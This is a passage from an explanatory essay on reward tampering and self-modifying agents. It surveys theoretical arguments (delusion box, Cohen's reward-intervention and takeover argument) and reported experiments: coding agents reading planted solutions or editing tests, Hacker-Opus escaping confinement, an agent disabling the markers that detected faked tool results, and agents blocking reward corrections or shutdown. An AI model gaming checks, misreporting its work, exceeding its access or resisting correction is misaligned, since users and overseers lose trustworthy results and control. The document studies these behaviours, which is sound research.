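Hibbard also points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent depends heavily on P, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as necessary. Since 1/(2 − r̄) is never below one half, the argument does not settle what an agent does if it thinks the box unlikely.

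### An agent that protects its own code

The agent is safe while it uses the delusion box because its code cannot be damaged. Ring and Orseau therefore made a second change, which let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 at each step when its code matches the original and 0 otherwise.

They then considered a simple case in which the environment can replace the reinforcement-learning agent with only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to deliver a reward of 1, which it gets at every step until the simpleton replaces it and the reward falls to 0. Its reward is therefore 1 in exactly the cases where the survival agent's utility is 1. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they choose the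 same actions, even if the reward was meant for something else, such as warmth.

The possible meanings of "a threat to itself" differ most in this case. Such an agent would protect its code very well but abandon its intended function altogether, so it would threaten itself only if "itself" means the function rather than the code.

It can do so because it forges only the reward and still receives its other observations, including any signs of danger. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations with forged ones, so they can no longer perceive their real surroundings. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before it uses the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because the information it needs to stay alive also causes prediction errors.

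### Rewriting the goal

Tom Everitt and co-authors studied a more direct kind of self-modification in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), using two models. In one, each action also selects the agent's next policy. In the other, each action also selects its next utility function, which measures how good an outcome is. The two models have mostly similar consequences, but some pitfalls occur only when the agent can change its utility function.

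The main pitfall depends on which function the agent uses to judge plans. Suppose the controller, which could already heat the room, heat the air at its sensor or do nothing, can now also rewrite its scoring function to always return 100.

| Plan | Judged by the function it would have afterwards | Judged by its current function |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | 85 | 85 |
| Heat the air at the sensor | 95 | 95 |
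| Rewrite the function, then do nothing | 100 | 10 |

A controller that uses the first column rewrites its reward function and lets the flat go cold, while one that uses the second column has no reason to do either. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call the second design current-RF optimization ("RF" stands for reward function) and recommend it to prevent an agent from tampering with its reward function.

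But the best plan in the second column is to heat the air at the sensor. The design protects the reward function the engineers wrote, including its flaw, and can make the flaw harder to repair. Suppose the engineers notice the warm sensor and prepare a corrected function, under which the controller would heat the room. By its current function, the controller would score 10 points lower if it accepted the correction, so it has a reason to block the update if it can foresee it and is able to block it.

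Other proposals deal with forged inputs. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the inner reward ř from the observed reward r, and links them by a "self-delusion function" that depends on the state s:

r = dₛ(ř).

In a state where the agent has altered its sensor to always report 1, dₛ returns 1 for every ř. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent seeks such states because it tries to maximise r. The paper's alternative treats r as evidence about an unknown true utility function. A reading from an altered sensor gives no evidence of what people want, and the alternative restricts the agent's actions so that it gains nothing by manufacturing such readings.

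Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. A controller built this way would use all its sensors to estimate the temperature of the bedrooms, and its utility would depend on that estimate. Forging a reading would not help, because the model would include the forgery. The model might be wrong, but Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself. That is true, but the remedy still replaces a flaw in the sensor with possible flaws in the model, which optimisation can also exploit.

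### What a proof protects

The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, sets a much stricter condition on self-modification. The machine starts with a formal description of its own code, its environment and its utility, and searches for proofs about them. It rewrites part of itself only when it has proved that the rewrite will bring more expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. The condition applies to every part of the machine. Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's point that the machine would change even its utility function only if the change were provably useful according to the current one.

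A Gödel machine that controlled the heating would therefore reject a plan to rewrite its scoring function and do nothing, because its current function scores that plan at 10. But suppose its formal utility is the sensor's score and it has been heating the room. It might then prove that new code, which heats the air at the sensor, would raise its utility from 85 to 95. The proof would be valid and the machine would adopt the code, but the comfort of the people in the room would drop from 90 to 40. The proof compares the two programs only by the formal utility, so it cannot protect anything that the utility leaves out. Ring and Orseau note in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the delusion box.

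The proof also inherits any error in the description of the environment, such as heat-loss figures from a mild autumn. (The later Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with tests, so it relies on the tests to measure the right thing.)

### When an agent investigates its reward

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent would come to believe in the delusion box. The 2022 paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, gave a reason why it might. Cohen explained the argument on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

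Cohen's thought experiment starts with a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and that is never wrong. Engineers point a camera at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. This removes the usual difficulty of writing down what people want. After some training, the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The reward could be the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera records, which is the proximal model. The two numbers have always been equal, so both models fit the data perfectly.

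The agent can find out which model is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, and this refutes the distal model. An agent that maximises reward then has a reason to control what the camera sees, and the state of the world matters to it only as a means of doing so.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
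2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so recognises when a test is worth making.
3. It does not regard the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing costs little compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

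The first four lead to the experiment with the paper, and the last two lead to disaster. Once Cohen's agent controls the camera, it can always use more energy and materials to reduce the chance of losing control, for example from one in a million to one in ten million. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result as a competition for resources that people would lose, leaving no energy for growing food.

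Cohen identifies cases where the assumptions fail. A chess program would probably violate the third, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a planet, a computer and a simulated board. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards violates the fourth, because a test would use up too much of that short period. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the second.

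One of the podcast's hosts suggested an easier fix, covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that the proximal model would then predict that reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button that cancels it. He thought it worth investigating whether enough exceptions like this might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider.

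Another possible safeguard, and a natural one in a connected environment, is to have other agents keep watch. Cohen doubts that this works if the watchers also meet the assumptions, because a more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument depends on the watchers pursuing a kind of reward that the more capable agent can provide.

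### Does training produce agents that pursue reward?

These arguments begin with an agent that chooses its actions to maximize expected reward. AIXI does this by definition, but the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that trained systems generally do not. In the training methods Turner considers, reward only strengthens or weakens the habits that led to it, and the policy need not represent reward. The hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea compared this to dog breeding. A breeder picks the puppy that does best at some task out of ten and breeds from it, but none of the dogs learns that there was a selection.

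On this view, training might leave the heating controller with a habit such as heating whenever the reading falls below 68°F. If the controller never sent a calibration command during training, no reward strengthened that action. A more sophisticated controller might work out that sending the command would raise its reward and still have no tendency to send it.

Turner's argument holds only if training shapes the agent's other aims before the agent stumbles on tampering or starts to choose actions by thinking about reward. This assumption seems reasonable for a robot trained from scratch, but less so for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. Turner now accepts that this makes reward-seeking more likely than it first appeared. The argument also offers little reassurance about systems that, like AIXI, explicitly plan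 by predicting reward.

Cohen gave two answers on the podcast. The first is that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any person at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it. The second is that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks must learn about its goal from something it observes, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. For example, an agent playing a series of new video games has to discover what counts as success in each one, and might use the score on the screen.

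The second answer gives good reason to think such an observation is needed, but not enough reason to expect interference. An agent that treats a score as evidence about its goal, rather than as the goal itself, gains nothing by forging the score. Value reinforcement learning is an attempt to build this kind of agent. Cohen's argument therefore needs a further premise, that ordinary training tends to produce agents that pursue the signal itself. Turner's needs the premise that such training tends to produce agents that pursue something the signal happened to accompany. Neither premise follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Experiments that give language models a chance to tamper are a better way to decide between them.

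Turner's argument also doesn't rule out most self-exploitation. A controller can learn to heat only the hall because reward strengthened that habit, even if its policy contains no representation of reward. An agent with aims other than reward may try to take control of its reward to preserve those aims, if it understands that future rewards will change them.

### Would a capable agent hack its reward and stop?

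A different objection is that the agent does pursue reward and would therefore be harmless. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made this argument in a tongue-in-cheek tweet, reproduced in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. The "theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, is that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". On this view, such a machine would have no reason to conquer the world because it could edit a number in its own memory instead.

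Over a long period, an agent gains from editing its reward only if the edit lasts. Suppose the heating controller can overwrite its reward with 1, the maximum, at every five-minute step. The flat goes cold, and after a day, or 288 steps, the owner notices and switches the controller off for good. Heating the flat as intended would have earned 0.85 per step. Over that day the hack earns more, 288 against about 245. Over a year of 105,120 steps, heating as intended earns about 89,000, while the hack still earns only 288. The controller would earn the most, 105,120, by hacking the reward and also preventing the owner from switching it off.

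Cohen gave the same answer when a host suggested that an agent would find it easier to edit its own code than to take over the world. The agent would have to do both, Cohen said, because people would otherwise shut it down. Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion in 2011, when their reward-maximising agent turned into a survival agent.

Bach's conclusion therefore requires an agent with a short horizon, less than about 28 hours in this example. An agent whose objective penalized effort might also stop early, if guarding the reward took enough effort. But whether a task is "harder" makes no difference to an agent that values only reward, and Cohen remarks that it is unclear how to give such an agent a dislike of spending energy. An agent that had to blind itself to hack its reward, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does, would also be less able to defend itself.

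The opposite conclusion holds only if guarding the reward is likely to succeed. If a failed attempt gets the controller switched off at once, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 85 per cent, because heating the room as intended earns 85 per cent of the maximum reward. Below that level, even a controller that maximises only its reward will go on heating the room. The owner could then infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do if it controlled more devices.

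## Experiments on reward gaming by single agents

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark.

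The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit. It learned to drive in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, without finishing the race.

The boat meets every condition for self-exploitation. Its own training led it to the lagoon, where its score rose while the race went unfinished. This was gaming rather than tampering, because the game counted every target correctly. The flaw was already in the game, and nobody had planted it to trap the agent. The hackability theorems leave open whether training will reach the worse policy, and in this case it did.

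The boat is a single case, so later researchers have tried to measure how often this happens. Most of them study coding agents, in which a language model reads a task, runs commands on a computer, reads the output and continues. The intended function is a program that does what the task describes, and the proxy is whether the program passes a set of tests. The model's weights usually stay fixed during the experiment, so any optimisation happens within a single attempt, as the agent looks for a way to pass, though earlier training may have taught it to game tests.

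### Answers left in reach

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran one of the larger counts of hacks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They started with 89 realistic command-line tasks, such as training a text classifier. To each they added a folder named "admin" containing the reference solution and the tests used to grade the work, as if somebody had left them there by accident. Monitoring software logged every access to these files, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether a hack had occurred.

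Five agents attempted every task under five instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs, of which 2,183 finished and were counted. The first instruction gave the ordinary task with no warning. The other four warned of an unspecified vulnerability, warned of an unspecified information leak, forbade the use of solution or test files, or named the "admin" folder and forbade reading it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the monitor recorded a hack.

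| Model | No warning | Vulnerability | Leak | No solutions or tests | Folder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Warnings worked well for four of the five models, and worked better the more they revealed. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate rose from 47.7 per cent (41 runs) to 59.8 per cent (52 runs) under the vaguest warning. With one run per task, a difference of this size could be chance. The clearer result is that neither vague warning lowered Gemini's rate, while both lowered the rate of every other model. In one run, Gemini considered whether the planted solution might be the exploit it had been warned about, and concluded that using it was "valid problem-solving".

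Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic condition, because a designer who could name a flaw could usually remove it. Under that warning, even the model that opened the files least often did so in more than one run in ten.

Roth and colleagues describe all these rates as lower bounds. The monitor covers only the planted files, so an agent that cheated in another way, such as by exploiting a weakness in the original task, counts as honest. Terminal Bench has had such weaknesses, although the study used a revised version in which 28 tasks had been corrected.

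The figures in the first column may be too high for another reason. Roth and colleagues write that a note inside the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note they reproduce only explains what the files are for. An agent given no other warning broke no instruction by opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read a test file containing the full solution, and offered to do the task again without it. Users would disagree about whether that was cheating or resourcefulness. The last column is less ambiguous because those agents were told not to read the folder's contents. Even then, GLM-5.2 ran the files instead, reasoning that the instruction had not mentioned running them.

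### Why there is no single hacking rate

Roth and colleagues also tried four of the models, all except Gemini, on two older tests. Each model hacked between 78 and 100 per cent of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, but no more than 2 per cent on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench. The results differed this much even though all three tests are meant to measure reward hacking in coding agents.

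*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two established benchmarks and makes them impossible. If a function's description implies that it should return 4 for some input, an altered test might require 5. A correct program must fail that test, so every pass is a hack. An agent can pass by editing the test, which is reward tampering, or by writing a program that treats the tested input as a special case, which is reward gaming.

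*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming puzzles and left the tests where the agents could read or edit them. Three commercial coding agents hacked between 0.7 and 2.1 per cent of the 145 puzzles with fair tests. The other nine puzzles were ambiguous because their tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the description, and the same agents hacked between two and four of these. Nine puzzles are a small sample, but the difference suggests that hacking depends a lot on whether an honest solution can pass.

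*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly describes ImpossibleBench as measuring whether a model can fabricate a pass when no honest one is possible, not whether it will take a shortcut when it could do the task properly.

The measured rate of hacking also depends on what counts as a hack. Besides outright hacks, Gabor and colleagues recorded "heuristic" solutions, such as a program that works out small cases and answers 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, produced these for 20.7 per cent of the fair puzzles. Counting them as hacks would raise its hacking rate from 2.1 to 22.8 per cent.

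Instructions can change the cheating rate more than any of this. Zhong and colleagues tested several wordings, all of which forbade changing the tests, on impossible puzzles. GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time when told to follow the description and pass all the tests, but 1 per cent of the time when told to stop and report any test that contradicted the description. The same change reduced the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from above 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Strict wording helped less on repairs to large software projects, and GPT-5 still cheated on 54 per cent of one set. Giving it a way to abandon the task and call for a human reduced this to 9 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

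In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the description and one that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the description, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. Ozer and Nti then added one sentence that gave the description priority over any test that contradicted it and invited the agent to report the conflict. With that sentence added, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs.

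In 97 per cent of the runs with cheating, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the description, so misunderstanding alone is unlikely to explain the cheating. In about a third of these runs, the agent considered whether somebody would notice. However, the original instructions did conflict, and satisfying the test and then reporting the problem is less worrying than hiding it. Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 70 of the 83 runs in which it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120.

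Asking a model what it would do cannot replace these tests. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 hypothetical dilemmas before the coding tasks, and it never chose a shortcut. Its measured hacking rate has since been 0, at most 2, 34.5, 86 or at least 78 per cent, depending on the test and the instructions. Anyone quoting a model's hacking rate therefore needs to state what flaw was available, whether an honest solution could have passed, and what the model had been told.

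### Harder tasks and fruitless searches

Roth and colleagues found that agents cheated more on harder tasks. They measured difficulty by how long the models took to solve each task legitimately. Zhong and colleagues, however, found that agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier.

The two results are compatible because the shortcuts require different amounts of effort. Opening a planted answer takes the same effort whether the task is easy or hard, so it saves more work on a hard task. An agent may have to understand much of a large software project before it can satisfy a contradictory test, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is why agents cheated less on their harder tasks. Hard tasks also take longer, which gives an agent more time to come across a planted folder. This may partly explain Roth and colleagues' result, although half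 of the first hacks in their runs occurred within the first quarter of the attempt.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined what agents do when there is no answer to find. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. These projects keep a record of every version, so a careless copy may include later versions that contain the solution. Gui removed the later versions, cut off the network and gave the agents read-only access to the files. Eight models, and Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, attempted each task three times.

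Nearly every model went looking for the answer anyway. Typically an agent began honestly, got stuck, and then searched the project's records for a later version. Some agents then looked for deleted records or searched the rest of the machine for another copy of the project. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that benchmarks sometimes leave the solution behind. It searched the records, the network and the disk before working on the task.

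Gui recorded suspicious searches by MiniMax M3.1 Flash on nine of the ten tasks that did not come from Linux, by Kimi K3 on four and by Kimi K2.7 Code on one. Claude Opus 4.8 made one suspicious search across all 20 tasks. Gui thinks it was ordinary engineering, because the agent was looking through the installed software to repair a failed build. Some of the other models' searches may also have been innocent, since engineers do look at installed libraries. Gui did not test GPT models because they were incompatible with the software that ran the agents.

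There were two tasks on which no model searched, and both were trivial. One was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice. More models searched on other tasks, and Gui takes this contrast as evidence that difficulty triggers the attempt. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varies between repeated attempts. The reward varies as little on tasks that agents always fail as on tasks they always solve. The comparison is therefore between easy and borderline tasks, and omits those that agents always fail.

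These searches found nothing and raised no score, so they do not count as self-exploitation. But they show that some agents look for flaws as well as using those they come across. Gui believes the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible and would explain why models of similar ability differ so much, but we can't determine what a model encountered during training from records of what it does afterward.

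### Planted flaws and real ones

Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and ImpossibleBench put a flaw in every task, so they measure how often an agent exploits a flaw when there is one. They don't measure how often agents exploit flaws in ordinary work, which also depends on how many tasks contain a flaw that the agent can reach.

If an agent opened accessible answers as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did when given no warning, and one real task in a hundred had such answers, it would cheat in about one task in 290. If half of all tasks had them, it would cheat in about one in six. Both proportions are illustrative, and the experiments do not establish which is closer to the truth.

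Some evidence comes from flaws that nobody planted. Gabor and colleagues report a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 attempts (2.3 per cent) at METR's own tasks. Other figures are much higher. Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes coding software, in which most of one leading model's successes on a public benchmark came from retrieving the published fix instead of working it out. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which introduced the method of planting detectable hacks, cites earlier work in which hacking alone achieved near-perfect scores on some of the main benchmarks.

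Benchmarks differ from most programming work because they have answer keys, and many draw on public software that somebody has already repaired. A person who asks an agent to write a new program usually has no reference solution to leak. But programmers often write faulty tests, so ImpossibleBench, which uses such tests, may be closer to daily practice than experiments in which the agent can find the answers. An agent that changes a correct program to fit a faulty test does real damage, because its user will see every test pass.

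### What gaming does to the rest of a model's behaviour

In the examples so far, the harm has stayed within the task. The boat failed to finish its race but did not become worse at anything else. With language models, training that rewards gaming might also change how a model behaves where there is nothing to game. The damage to its intended function could then extend beyond the flawed task.

According to Zhong and colleagues, Denison and colleagues reported early evidence in 2024 that language models trained in simple environments they could game went on to hack more complex ones. The models sometimes altered their own reward function and training code and avoided detection, although the simple environments had not directly taught such tampering. The experiment showed that this progression can happen in a sequence of tasks built to look for it.

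Late in 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid ran experiments closer to real training, using coding environments from Anthropic's own production training that were vulnerable to known hacks. Because models rarely found the hacks on their own, the team either described them in the prompt or first trained the model on invented documents about them. In unrelated tests, models that had learned to hack cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share their developers' aims.

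The team found that three remedies worked. They were preventing the hacking, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which the team tells the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but because hacking no longer violates its instructions, it may not learn that it is the kind of system that defies them.

Other groups have had mixed success reproducing these results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the prompt described three hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most training runs. In the other version, about 70,000 invented documents, rather than the prompt, described the hacks, and two of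 the four models learned to use them.

Wider misbehaviour appeared, but not consistently. After training on the documents, the hacking models' average rate of misaligned answers ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. Most of this came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65 per cent in one run. The documents are also a confounding factor, because they raised misalignment in two of the four models before reward-based training began. Inoculation prompting gave less clear results than at Anthropic. In the one model tested, runs that used it had the worst scores on two of the tests.

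In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, in a varied set of hackable environments without the documents, letting them discover the hacks for themselves. Both models came to hack frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Both scored about zero on the Anthropic study's tests of wider misbehaviour, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Forbidding hacking in the strongest terms reduced it only briefly, and the hacking still brought no wider misalignment.

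Yudelson and Ivanov rule out the possibility that the two models are immune to broad misalignment, since both develop it when trained directly on examples of insecure code. They suggest, among other explanations, that the invented documents teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps a villain's, whereas a model that finds its own hacks learns only a collection of tricks. They also concede that their training may have been too weak.

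Yudelson and Ivanov's results bear on the dispute between Cohen, who expects capable agents to pursue reward itself, and Turner, who expects training to leave agents with habits that reward happened to strengthen. The models' behavior looks closer to what Turner expects. An agent pursuing reward itself would have kept looking for better exploits, but in unfamiliar environments the models often tried the first one they came up with and then stopped, even where a little exploration would have revealed a better one.

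A larger experiment at Anthropic suggests the opposite. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They intended this as a plausible version of ordinary training without efforts to prevent reward hacking. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function and gave advice on biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. In simulated security tests, it escaped its confinement and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

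That before-and-after comparison makes the training a likely cause, although it doesn't by itself separate the effect of the hacking from that of everything else the model learned. The pattern of behaviour is more telling. Hacker-Opus misbehaved when there was a visible grader to satisfy, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misconduct would have earned a reward. This is much closer to Cohen's agent than to a set of habits, but Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model cared about reward beyond the task in hand, whereas Cohen's agent seeks lasting control of its reward.

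The two experiments differ in model, scale and environments, so it is not clear which difference matters. If scale matters, the problem will grow. In an assessment of recent security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance, and that it is repairing or removing environments that encourage misbehaviour. Checking the finished model is a poor substitute for fixing training, since Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from the usual alignment tests that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus.

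## Experiments on systems that modify or retrain themselves

A coding agent that does not modify itself gains one undeserved pass if it opens a planted answer file, then starts the next task unchanged. A self-evolving agent changes part of itself in response to feedback on each task and carries those changes into the next. If one of the changes exploits a flaw, every later version may inherit the exploit.

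Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write this loop as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Here θ is the agent before the update, θ′ is the agent after it, τ is the record of what the agent did, r is the feedback, and f is the rule that produces the update from θ, τ and r. The update can change the language model's weights, the memory of past tasks, the tools (small programs the agent can run) or the workflow (the order of steps the agent follows). Changing the weights takes further training. Memory, tools and workflow are text and code around the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that changes to them are usually faster and easier to reverse.

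Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, count a system with a memory as self-evolving only if it meets three further conditions: feedback guides the changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides what to change without a person approving each step. A heating controller that only logs temperatures fails the first condition. A controller would meet all three if it noticed that complaints stop when it preheats the hall, recorded this, and followed its own note the next winter.

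Self-modifying systems are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Most newer systems replace the user's judgment with an automatic score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The system starts with one coding agent, a short program built around a fixed language model, and keeps an archive of its working descendants. At each iteration it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes an improvement, and writes it into its own code. The new agent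 then attempts the benchmark, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code. The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used this system to fix a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and its result as ordinary text, without running the command. In one log, the model reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had not run them.

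The researchers counted such false claims by having each agent's program write special markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 on a task by avoiding these imitations, and up to 2 if it also used real tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

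In a run of 150 iterations, node 114, one of the agents, reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. Without the markers, the detector could not detect invented results, and the model could go on producing them. The edit looks like routine tidying because it stores the same information in another format, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". Selection by score would favour such an edit whether or not the agent aimed to deceive.

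Node 96 came second with a score of 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, which made false claims easier to detect, and had then tried remedies such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when no call had been made. This was a real but partial improvement, and anyone choosing by score alone would have chosen node 114 instead.

Node 114 tampered with its score by disabling part of the process that computed it. It meets the full test for self-exploitation when compared with node 96, because it served its purpose less well than that node did. It is unclear whether it meets the test when compared with the agent Zhang and colleagues started with, because they report only that node 114 failed to solve the problem, not that it made more false claims than that agent.

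They also found that agents hacked the score more often when they could see the functions that checked for false claims. They give no rates, and node 114 appeared in a run where those functions were hidden. Hiding them did not protect the markers, which were in code the agent could rewrite.

### Checks that the optimiser can reach

Lin and colleagues call the general form of this problem "optimizer-optimizee collapse". When an agent redesigns its own structure, any guardrail or permission check within that structure is another component to optimise. Suppose a heating controller can rewrite its own program, and one line of the program caps the boiler's temperature. If the cap lowers the controller's reward, versions without it will score higher and replace those that have it. A mechanical cut-out on the boiler would remain, because no edit to the program can remove it.

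The benchmarks that self-modifying agents use to test themselves are also a weak point. Roesner and Kohno (2026) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that an attacker who supplies a poisoned benchmark can lead some of these agents to write insecure code in later, unrelated tasks.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines how common such edits are without an attacker, using a language model to inspect the published records of five systems. The model flagged tampering in all five, from 18.3 per cent of iterations in AFlow to 84.6 per cent in ADAS, with 63.1 per cent in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the two systems with the longest runs, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent 80 to 100 iterations later.

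These rates should be discounted somewhat. In a trial on edits the researchers already knew to be tampering or harmless, the inspecting model caught about 75 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. At that rate, a change containing ten harmless edits would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless edits in the trial were close counterparts of the tampered ones. More importantly, Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if it breaks a rule of sound measurement or record-keeping, whether or not it raises the score. Many of their findings may therefore be sloppiness rather than self-exploitation. This may be why Zhang and colleagues, who looked for harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents their system produced, reported none.

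If the problem is that the optimiser can reach the check, moving the check out of reach should help. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built such a system, AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Each agent works towards scores it can see, but the system keeps a rewritten agent only if its solutions do better on private data the agent never sees. In one eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

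The researchers then measured reward hacking on a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and saw only how fast each program ran by itself. Srikanth and colleagues put the programs into real training runs to see how much of the gain survived. The final agent's rate of reward hacking was 32 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the original agent and 39 per cent for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, printed in an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), 73.8 per cent of optimisations on such tasks improved the visible score without any real gain.

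This is good evidence that self-modification need not increase hacking, though the rates rest on 38 test cases per agent and Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites made the difference. They also describe a scoring script that failed every test case if a single one crashed. The final agent contained a patch for this, which they describe as the system repairing a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair also stood to raise the agent's own score, so it is weak evidence of what the system would do if honesty lowered that score. The repair also suggests that the agent had some access to the scoring and might have been able to tamper with it.

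### Learning the wrong lesson

An agent can also deteriorate by learning a bad lesson from its own experience, even when its scoring process stays intact. Shao and colleagues call this misevolution. They looked for it in each of the four parts of itself that an agent can change.

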